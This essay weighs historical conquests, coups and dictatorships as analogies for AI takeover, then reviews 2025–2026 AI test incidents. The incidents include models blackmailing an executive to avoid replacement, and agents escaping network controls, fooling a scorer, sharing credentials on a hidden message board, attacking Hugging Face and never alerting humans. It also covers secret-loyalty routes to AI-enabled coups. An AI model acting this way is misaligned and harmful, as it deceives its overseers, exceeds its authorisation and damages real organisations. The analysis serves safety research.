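Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he took his original figures from Wikipedia. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed. The original records are biased. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs present an exploitative campaign as a just war. Since they were writing to justify themselves, the Spaniards probably also exaggerated their own cleverness and said too little about their allies.

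### Who did the fighting

If the Aztec empire had five million people, it outnumbered Cortés's original force by 10,000 to one. But the two sides in the final battle were much closer in size. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and the attackers in about the same range. Only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the attackers was Spanish.

The fall of Tenochtitlan is a poor example of 500 people overpowering millions, because most of the attackers were local people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Tlaxcala's leaders, for example, were already thinking about rebelling when Cortés took shelter there, and they could reasonably have thought that they were using him.

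Kokotajlo accepts this and builds his theory on it. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process: a would-be ruler persuades people to obey and defeats rivals a few at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI that took over this way would only need to be stronger than its next opponent, not everyone else combined.

Skill may help explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge instead of the Tlaxcalans, but there are other possible explanations. The Spaniards were outsiders with no old feuds, which could have made them acceptable leaders for cities that distrusted one another. They could also get ships and recruits from across the Atlantic. And their control was less complete than it looks on a map of the Spanish empire. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant pointed out that the Spaniards at first left most native power structures in place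 and worked through local elites, and took a very long time to establish more direct control.

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay said he had overlooked the main cause, disease. He replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that Albuquerque had no such help. He also thought disease could not have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent. If so, the conquerors still beat opponents a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times.

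That calculation assumes that a society with a tenth of its people has a tenth of its strength. A critic objected that such a society might hardly function, because so many of the people who gave and carried out orders would be dead. The objection is good in principle, but most of the deaths in Mexico came after the conquest. It is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic came before Pizarro and may have helped cause the civil war. Kokotajlo answers that disease helped the conquerors mainly by creating chaos. If so, the lesson for AI is narrower, since a small force might be able to take over only when something else has already thrown society into disorder.

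The importance of technology is also hard to estimate. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, that many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that Cortés's expedition was nearly destroyed several times. Others put more weight on horses, because people who had never faced cavalry did not know how to stop a charge.

Kokotajlo suggests that superior strategy explains whatever part of the conquerors' success technology seems unable to explain. But that part also includes the effects of luck, disease, civil war and the advantages of being an outsider, and three cases are too few to separate them. He argues that if the conquerors were no more cunning than their enemies, his conclusion is even stronger, because an even smaller advantage was enough. That follows only if their success was repeatable. If they won because a civil war happened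 to be under way, an AI with the same small advantage could not count on winning.

### The expeditions nobody cites

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases selectively. He knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. This is better than collecting favourable examples, because the prediction could have failed. But he was looking for another success, and he would have found disasters too if he had looked for them.

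Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor had sent to arrest Cortés, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 men marched inland with him, and four survived. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He died on the expedition, and about half of his men reached Mexico, having conquered nothing. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept much of their land for another three centuries. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea route to its rivals.

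De Soto's failure is especially informative because he had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. He had the same kind of weapons and horses, had seen Pizarro kidnap an emperor, and took local chiefs hostage himself. But the region he invaded was divided into many chiefdoms, so no single hostage could give him control of it. This suggests that the Aztecs and Incas were vulnerable partly because so many people obeyed one man. If the same is true of AI, a country that runs its army, banks and power grid through one system would be easier to take over than one that uses several independent systems.

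When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed expeditions, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. It is fair to separate the two points, since starving on an expedition is a different kind of failure from being defeated by an empire. Spain conquered both of the large empires it attacked there, but two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate.

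Lists of historical precedents for AI takeover have since grown much longer. They include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia, the East India Company's rise in Bengal, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023. These lists show how varied takeovers can be, but they rarely include failed attempts, so a longer list doesn't mean that takeovers are likely.

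Failed attempts to take power are often easy to find near successful ones. Three weeks before the Normans won at Hastings in 1066, the English destroyed another invading army, led by the king of Norway. He had come with about 300 ships, and the survivors needed only 24 to go home. About two months before the Bolsheviks took Petrograd, General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the city. Railway workers held up the trains, and agitators talked the soldiers out of fighting.

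Political scientists have counted failed coups as well as successful ones. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or just under half, succeeded. The forces involved were often small. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

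A success rate of one half is worrying, but it doesn't apply directly to AI. Plotters usually wait until they think they can win, and the count leaves out plots that were abandoned or exposed early. Most of the plotters were also officers or politicians who already had some power over the state. A misaligned AI could choose its moment too, but it might have to start with much less power. And taking over one country is easier than taking over the world, since foreign governments can stay independent of the new ruler.

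Defenders may also learn from other people's defeats. Japan faced much better-armed Western powers in the 1850s, but kept its independence and modernised its forces. Its leaders knew what had recently happened to China, whereas the Inca emperor apparently did not know what Cortés had done in Mexico. People have had years of warning about AI takeover, so their position is more like Japan's. The warning will help only if they recognise the danger when it comes, which may be harder with a system that has been useful for years than with a foreign fleet.

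### No dictator rules alone

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards. One man can't physically force thousands of armed men to obey, so they have to believe that obeying is right, profitable, or at least safer than refusing.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that every dictator faces two problems: controlling the population and sharing power with the allies who help him do it. The allies are usually the greater danger. Svolik found that of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, government insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32.

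In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain how this dependence affects the way rulers treat people. They distinguish the "selectorate", everyone with some say in who rules, from the "winning coalition", the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend and a population of ten million. If he needs the support of half the population, he can give each supporter only $20, so he does better to spend the money on roads or clean water that benefit them all. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $100,000 and ignore everyone else.

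Supporters are also more loyal when they are easy to replace. If the ruler picks his 1,000 supporters from 100,000 candidates, a supporter who helps a rival to power has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a place in the rival's coalition. She will probably stay with the ruler even if he pays her badly. If there are only 2,000 candidates, her chance is 50 per cent, and the ruler has to treat her much better.

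This theory suggests that a ruler's need for supporters protects those supporters much more than anyone else. A dictator may let a province starve so that he can pay his officers. He can also find people willing to commit atrocities, and some of the worst crimes in history had hundreds of thousands of participants.

Still, rulers' dependence on other people has sometimes limited what they could do even to those outside the coalition. Hitler needed public support for the war, and in August 1941 he ordered a halt to the Nazi programme of gassing disabled people after relatives and clergy had begun to protest. The programme had killed about 70,000 people by then. The killing later continued less openly, by starvation and lethal injection.

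Officials can also defeat a new ruler by refusing to work for him. In March 1920 soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, head of the German government. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the government buildings, but he gave up within five days because too few people would help him govern.

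### What happens when a ruler dies

Most dictators' personal projects end by the time the dictator dies. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the men who had carried out his orders for years dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom he had accused of murder plots, and ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. They kept the one-party state, but they did not want to keep living in fear of arrest. But a dictator's death doesn't always bring much change, as in North Korea, where power has passed from father to son to grandson.

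These examples could be coincidences, because countries change for many reasons. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They could not just compare growth before and after every change of leader, because growth affects who stays in power. For example, a president is more likely to lose an election when the economy is doing badly (Olken, *Leaders*, lecture slides). So they looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may be motivated by conditions in the country.

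Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. The study used the 57 deaths that were natural or accidental and had enough growth data before and after them. For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, excluding the year of the death. They then tested whether the changes were larger than the country's ordinary fluctuations in growth would produce.

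Their main statistic, J, would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. It was 1.312, which means that the variation in growth across these deaths was 31 per cent greater than expected. From this they estimated θ, the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders are no more alike than leaders picked at random, then

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

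where σ is the normal variation in annual growth (6 percentage points) and T is the number of years in each period (5). This gives 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster every year will be about a third larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been.

Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies but detected none in democracies. For autocracies, J was 1.621, and the same formula gives an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was stronger among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash.

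Autocrats' deaths did not reliably improve growth, despite the striking examples of Mao and Machel. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero. Some countries lost a bad leader and others lost a good one. The study is therefore evidence that a ruler's own aims and abilities matter more when nobody can overrule him, not that such rulers are usually bad. *Leader Value Added* points out that the study is also weak evidence about individual rulers, because growth can change after a leader's death for other reasons.

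Growth is also a poor measure of cruelty, since an economy can grow while its government tortures people. Jones and Olken looked at wars too and found no unusual change after leaders died, but they might have missed an effect because wars are rare.

The main finding probably carries over to AI quite well, because it doesn't depend on any particular human motive. If no party, court or legislature can block an agent's decisions, the outcome depends more on the agent's goals.

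Struggles over succession may help explain why no empire has ever covered the world. If every conquest made the next one easier, one might expect somebody to have conquered everyone. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk said that large premodern empires had rarely grown beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, but their empire split in a war of succession within a generation. Kokotajlo added that empires become harder to hold together as they span greater distances and more languages. An AI's copies could communicate across the world in under a second and might never need to choose an heir. They could still disagree, especially if they kept learning from different experiences.

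### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a report for Forethought that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them. If AI systems did these jobs, their loyalty would depend on their training. Kapp might have stayed in power if software had run the central bank and obeyed whoever occupied the chancellor's office.

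The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is that a head of state might openly insist that military AI systems obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, the army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

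AI systems could also have a secret loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might replace most of his engineers with AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually some of them might control weapons. A conspirator who relied on people instead would need to recruit them in many offices over many years, and any of them could confess.

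Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. They could use these systems to hack an army's robots, or to design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers to notice what was being made. They could also use them for ordinary politics, such as finding legal loopholes and winning over allies. Coups often succeed because people expect them to, so a plotter who controlled the army's AI advisers could have them all tell officers at the same moment that resistance was hopeless.

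In the terms of *The Logic of Political Survival*, AI could shrink the winning coalition from thousands of people to almost none. A ruler in that position would have no officers to pay. Davidson and his colleagues point out that he could discard even the people who had helped him take power. They also warn that a government that got most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. They compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to become less accountable.

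None of this was possible when they wrote the report in April 2025, and they say it would take AI far more capable than the systems of that time. They also don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. Companies, courts and legislatures will probably want military systems that follow the law. Such a system could be harder to corrupt than a human soldier because it would have no family to threaten and no hope of promotion. AI could therefore make coups easier or harder, depending on its training.

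Most of their recommendations are meant to restore somebody's ability to refuse. They want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups, and outside auditors to search for secret loyalties. They also want no one person to command enough military AI to seize power, and armies to buy their systems from several companies that don't all rely on the same AI. This last precaution would give an army some of the protection that the separate chiefdoms had against de Soto. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, but the authors hope that many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy.

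The same argument applies to an AI that wants power for itself. The report compares secret loyalties to the hidden aims that an AI might acquire by accident in training. The difference is that a misaligned AI keeps power instead of handing it to a person. A plotter might not know whether his AI was loyal or misaligned. He could use a misaligned AI to overthrow the government and get rid of everyone who might resist him, and then have nobody left to help him resist the AI.

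Until robots could replace them, the AI would still need people to keep its electricity on, but it wouldn't need their approval. Power-station engineers can't go on strike against an AI if they don't know it is running their company.

### Rulers who needed no one

Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, so nobody has had the kind of power that people fear an AI might get. Even the most powerful dictators had foreign enemies, needed guards and expected to die. We know how people behave when they have less to fear from others than most of us do, but not when they have nothing to fear.

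Even if cruelty tends to increase as checks on rulers weaken, it might not be greatest with no checks, because rulers are sometimes cruel out of fear of the people they depend on. Stalin killed many of his own officers and officials partly because he feared they would overthrow him, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would lack that motive. Such a ruler would also lack a motive for restraint, because he would not need anyone's goodwill. We can't tell from the record of dictators which change would matter more.

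The conquerors and dictators were also all human, and they wanted things that only living people could give them. The Spaniards treated the people they conquered atrociously, but they had a reason to keep many of them alive because they wanted labour and tribute. Most dictators want somebody to admire them. An AI with machines to do its work might want neither workers nor admirers. But it might also lack some of the motives that led humans to conquer, such as the desire for gold that brought the Spaniards to Mexico.

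## What tests and incidents show about AI systems

Developers and outside testers can observe what AI systems do, so we don't have to infer everything from human history. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the theoretical case for power-seeking "relatively strong" but the empirical evidence weak. At the time, she knew of no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

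The evidence she did find was mostly of specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. In one case, an agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing. In another, a healthcare algorithm used patients' expected costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

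Hadshar's evidence for power-seeking in AI consisted of theorems, the behavior of some agents in toy environments, and language model outputs that expressed a wish for more resources. She gave these outputs little weight, because a model might only be repeating the kind of thing people write about AI. She interviewed six existential risk researchers, and most of them considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative.

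Hadshar suggested that evidence of power-seeking in AI may have been weak in 2023 because the systems were not yet capable or goal-directed enough. This explanation was convenient, since the evidence would also have been weak if AI were never going to seek power. But only Hadshar's explanation gave reason to expect clearer examples as AI improved, and by 2026 they had appeared.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

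In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of how models behave when their goals or continued operation are under threat. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when the threat of replacement came with a conflict of goals. Fortune (2025) reported that in other fictional scenarios models lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets.

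The closest human comparison is an employee who is about to lose his job and finds compromising letters in his manager's desk. In the threshold model, the AI has almost nothing to lose, because it expects to be replaced even if it behaves well. So we can learn little from the test about an AI that could keep its position by working honestly.

The scenario was also contrived. Anthropic emphasised that it had limited the models' choices, and said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. The inbox contained little besides a threat and a guilty secret, much like the opening of a thriller, so a model trained on human writing might just have been continuing the story.

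In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it described the situation as real, but in less than 7 per cent of those in which it described it as a test. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only role-playing, since we would then expect Claude to blackmail him at least as often when it recognised the test. The difference also suggests, worryingly, that a model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a likely test.

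The rates would be easier to interpret alongside rates for people who had read the same emails and had the same few options. Most people would probably not blackmail anyone, but they would also risk prison and their friends' good opinion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence comes from an unstaged incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an internal-only research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

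METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Each agent had to break into a target program by using one particular flaw, and retrieve a piece of text as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't actually let anyone in. They didn't intend this, and the agents didn't know it at first. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but some noticed that others were using the same internal system. One agent left a message there asking for ideas, and this grew into a message board that about 1,200 agents used to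 exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof text for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked in order to fool it. Some hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

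The agents attacked a real company to evade a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had. These agents misjudged their situation, which the threshold model assumes an agent won't do.

Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some of its tests, investigated, and wiped the system the agents had been using. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day new agents were sending one another messages again.

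### Reasons for joining in

METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
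| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, but the first figure is so high that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall picture. Nearly all these agents were trying to pass their test. They resemble a locksmith who is being tested on one safe, finds that it can't be opened, and breaks into the firm next door in case the answers are there.

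The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Many noted that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So they were misaligned with OpenAI's intentions and hadn't just misunderstood the instructions. The incident is weaker evidence about their alignment with humanity, because we can't tell from it what they would do with great power.

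The third row of the table matters for the argument about instrumental convergence because two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials that would be useful for many purposes. Hadshar used Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, which covers a system's active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. The agents' conduct fits that definition fairly well, and the victim was a real company. Hadshar's statement that there were no convincing real-world examples was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date.

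Still, the agents seem to have wanted these things only as a means to an end. The agent that assigned the most work to others hoped for a time that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest when its helpers found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead. After Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, unlike Cortés after he lost Tenochtitlan.

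On 13 July, however, agents returned to OpenAI's internal system and gained administrator access to it. METR doesn't know whether or how they used this access. OpenAI has said the compromise of its infrastructure continued after that date, but METR didn't examine that later period.

### A crowd or a set of copies

Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent on a single day, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. This looks like the behaviour of people in a crowd, who do things together that few of them would have done alone.

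But agents could also have joined in such numbers without influencing one another much, because each may have been responding to the discovery itself. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample saw some benefit for their own task, while only 21 showed an interest in helping others and 25 had an assignment from another agent. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, so we would expect them to respond similarly to the same news. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some agents about the discovery without telling them that anyone had acted on it.

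The 90 per cent figure also excludes agents that never used the board, so it would be wrong to say that 90 per cent of OpenAI's agents chose to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. We can't conclude that the rest would have resisted temptation, because many had tasks they could solve and others may never have found the board.

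Some of the agents' conduct looks like loyalty to a group. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Other agents pressured them to do this. One agent was reluctant to give up the rest of its task budget, but eventually reasoned that the information was highly valuable to many and that sacrifice was rational.

These volunteers fit the threshold model well. Many believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen the proof text, so they expected to fail whatever they did. Like the agent in the last row of the earlier table, they had little to lose from a risky experiment. Recruiters looked for agents in this position or with little time left. Another agent, which still expected to pass, cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its score was too high.

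The threshold model doesn't explain why agents with nothing to lose helped other agents. Byrnes expects AI trained by reinforcement to be indifferent to everyone, but these agents were not indifferent to one another. They may have learned comradeship from human writing. A researcher at OpenAI also told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. But their concern for one another did little to protect Hugging Face. Humans, too, often care about their own group while harming outsiders, as Byrnes's readers pointed out when they cited Caesar's campaigns in Gaul.

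The main coordinator was probably more like a project manager than an ambitious ruler. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board (closer to a fifth at first), and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it used this influence to organise research into cheating, and METR describes no way for it to punish agents that refused. Other coordinators took over as the attack on Hugging Face grew.

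### What the agents refused to do

A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One judged the attack malicious and took no part. Another kept using its stolen access but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so would pose serious ethical risks.

In one case, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing a polite request to a researcher whose data it wanted. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the first working credentials for Hugging Face.

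This is consistent with Carlsmith's point that inhibitions work better when there are few routes to power. The agents followed their rule against manipulating people, but they had other ways to achieve their goals. People's scruples are uneven too, so a man who would never steal from a shop may readily lie to his insurance company.

None of the agents alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

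Hanson's case against a secret AI takeover depends on some AI being likely to report the plot. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had just a 0.25 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one report would have been 95 per cent. But the agents were not independent, so their silence was closer to one or two decisions than to 1,200.

This result weakens the hope that large numbers of AIs would automatically provide many potential informers. But it doesn't show that AIs in general won't inform on one another, because nobody had given these agents a reporting channel or told them to use one. If developers trained a model to report such things, every copy might do so.

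### Other tests, and GPT-6 Astra

Models besides those that attacked Hugging Face have also exceeded their instructions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported on tests of models' hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests.

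AISI then had its own incident while running seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two of them were Sol's. On its website, AISI describes the agents' conduct as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

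Anthropic had already disclosed something similar. In July 2026 the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. In such cases it matters whether the model believed its target was real. A soldier who fires on a village because he thinks it is part of an exercise has made a terrible mistake, but we would judge him differently if he knew that people lived there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly knew that their target was real.

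The evidence about OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to interpret because its test results conflict. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in workplace and browsing tests. In a test of whether models stayed within an authorised target, Sol went beyond it 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This comparison is OpenAI's own, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

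By contrast, AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Astra was running without some of its usual safeguards, and no real software was affected.

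If these rates count completed attacks, they depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose both models tried in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, the rates would be almost exactly those reported. Astra would then be more dangerous than Sol but no more inclined to break the rules. Similarly, a skilled burglar may be no more dishonest than a clumsy one.

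The score of zero also doesn't prove that the model never breaks the rules. A model that breaks them in 3 per cent of runs will get through 100 test runs without a violation about one time in 20. It may also behave better in the kinds of test its developers used to improve it than in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Astra can behave better than Sol in one setting and worse in another, and nobody has a complete list of the settings that matter.

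### Employees with impossible targets

People have done something similar to the Hugging Face attack. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because its employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank had given its staff sales targets that many could not meet honestly. It dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, but there is no reason to think they were unusually dishonest when it hired them.

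The test for analogies here is whether the factors that produced the fraud were also present at OpenAI, and to a large extent they were. The agents had targets they could not meet by permitted means, expected to be scored on results, and could see others cheating. The comparison suggests that developers should expect more rule-breaking when a task is impossible, and that they can reduce it by removing such tasks or by rewarding agents that admit they cannot complete them.

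The comparison is weaker for the restraints. Some Wells Fargo employees complained to the bank's ethics hotline, and others talked to the *Los Angeles Times*, which reported on the pressure in 2013. None of the agents told anyone. The employees also took years to do their damage, while the agents went from their first message on the main board to a break-in at Hugging Face in less than three days.

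OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so a single decision dealt with about 95 per cent of the offenders. No bank could discipline its staff that way. But the next model will have its own training, so it will not automatically inherit any lesson the offenders might have learned.

Companies routinely survive dishonest employees, partly because the employees can't do very much. This weakens the reassurance that people might take from comparing misaligned AI with misaligned employees. A cashier who is desperate to meet a target can open a false account, but she can't break into another bank's computers over the weekend. An AI that was only trying to meet a target could do far more damage, even with no ambition to rule. In Russell's example, a system gives everyone tumours although its only goal is to cure cancer.

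The end of the attack is not very reassuring either. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but by then a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped, all at about the same time. METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

### Signs of a wish to rule

An AI with a lasting aim to gain power might also cheat on a test, so cheating doesn't rule out such an aim. But we would expect other signs too. The AI might keep collecting access after it no longer needed more, hide its conduct from people as well as from scorers, or accept a worse score to gain more power.

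METR saw little of this. Agents often tried to evade automated checks, and in about 7 per cent of the records they disguised actions in small experiments, apparently to fool the scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about how to deceive humans, and the strongest examples involved making malicious changes look innocent to Hugging Face. Agents that sacrificed their scores did so to help other agents pass.

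The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence than answers to questions, because the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. They wrote quite openly there about faking their own records. If many had also been planning to take control of OpenAI, one might expect some to have mentioned it.

METR's findings call for caution for two reasons. First, the records were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR found no case of Sol lying, but said it could not be confident of detecting one. Second, METR had no mandate to find out how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

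According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators would themselves need to run the models in similar situations and examine their training data to answer those questions. They could investigate more thoroughly by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed. In October 2026, AISI published its own examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

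A simpler experiment would help distinguish an overzealous employee from an aspiring ruler. Researchers could put agents in a simulated version of the July tests, let them begin to break in somewhere, and then tell them convincingly that they had already passed. An agent that only wanted to pass would have no reason to continue.

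## Whether a person or an AI in sole control would be worse

Many people assume that a human with total power would be less bad than an AI, because a human would at least want some of the things that other people want. Others doubt this because of what people have done with far less power. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people behave when given power over others. No participant received much power, but the results are a reasonable place to start.

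### Supervisors who could cut pay

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated task. He told half that they had powers such as raising or cutting the workers' pay and transferring them, while the rest could use only persuasion. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16 per cent). They also gave their workers lower ratings, and only 35 per cent wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 per cent of the supervisors without powers.

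The 16 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds, because anyone who can offer a raise will sometimes offer one, and the other supervisors had only persuasion to use. The low ratings are more worrying. Supervisors with powers were more likely to attribute a worker's effort to something external, such as pay, and a boss who thinks his staff work only because he pays them may come to think less of them.

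MacLellan could find no replication of Kipnis's experiment in the forty years since, so he ran a small one for his undergraduate thesis. The participants who acted as supervisors hardly ever used power, whether or not he had given them any, and there was no obvious difference between the two groups in how they rated their workers. He recorded only 28 attempts at influence, which is far too few to refute Kipnis, but Kipnis's result also rests on a small sample of about 14 students with powers.

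A larger experiment at the University of Colorado is consistent with Kipnis's. Researchers randomly assigned about 300 students to more or less powerful roles. According to CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013), the students in more powerful roles attributed fewer distinctively human traits to their less powerful peers.

### Taking money from followers

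In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had participants play versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some real money and the others have to accept the decision.

Their first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. A leader with one follower could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and made their followers lose 180. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that harmed the followers.

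| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
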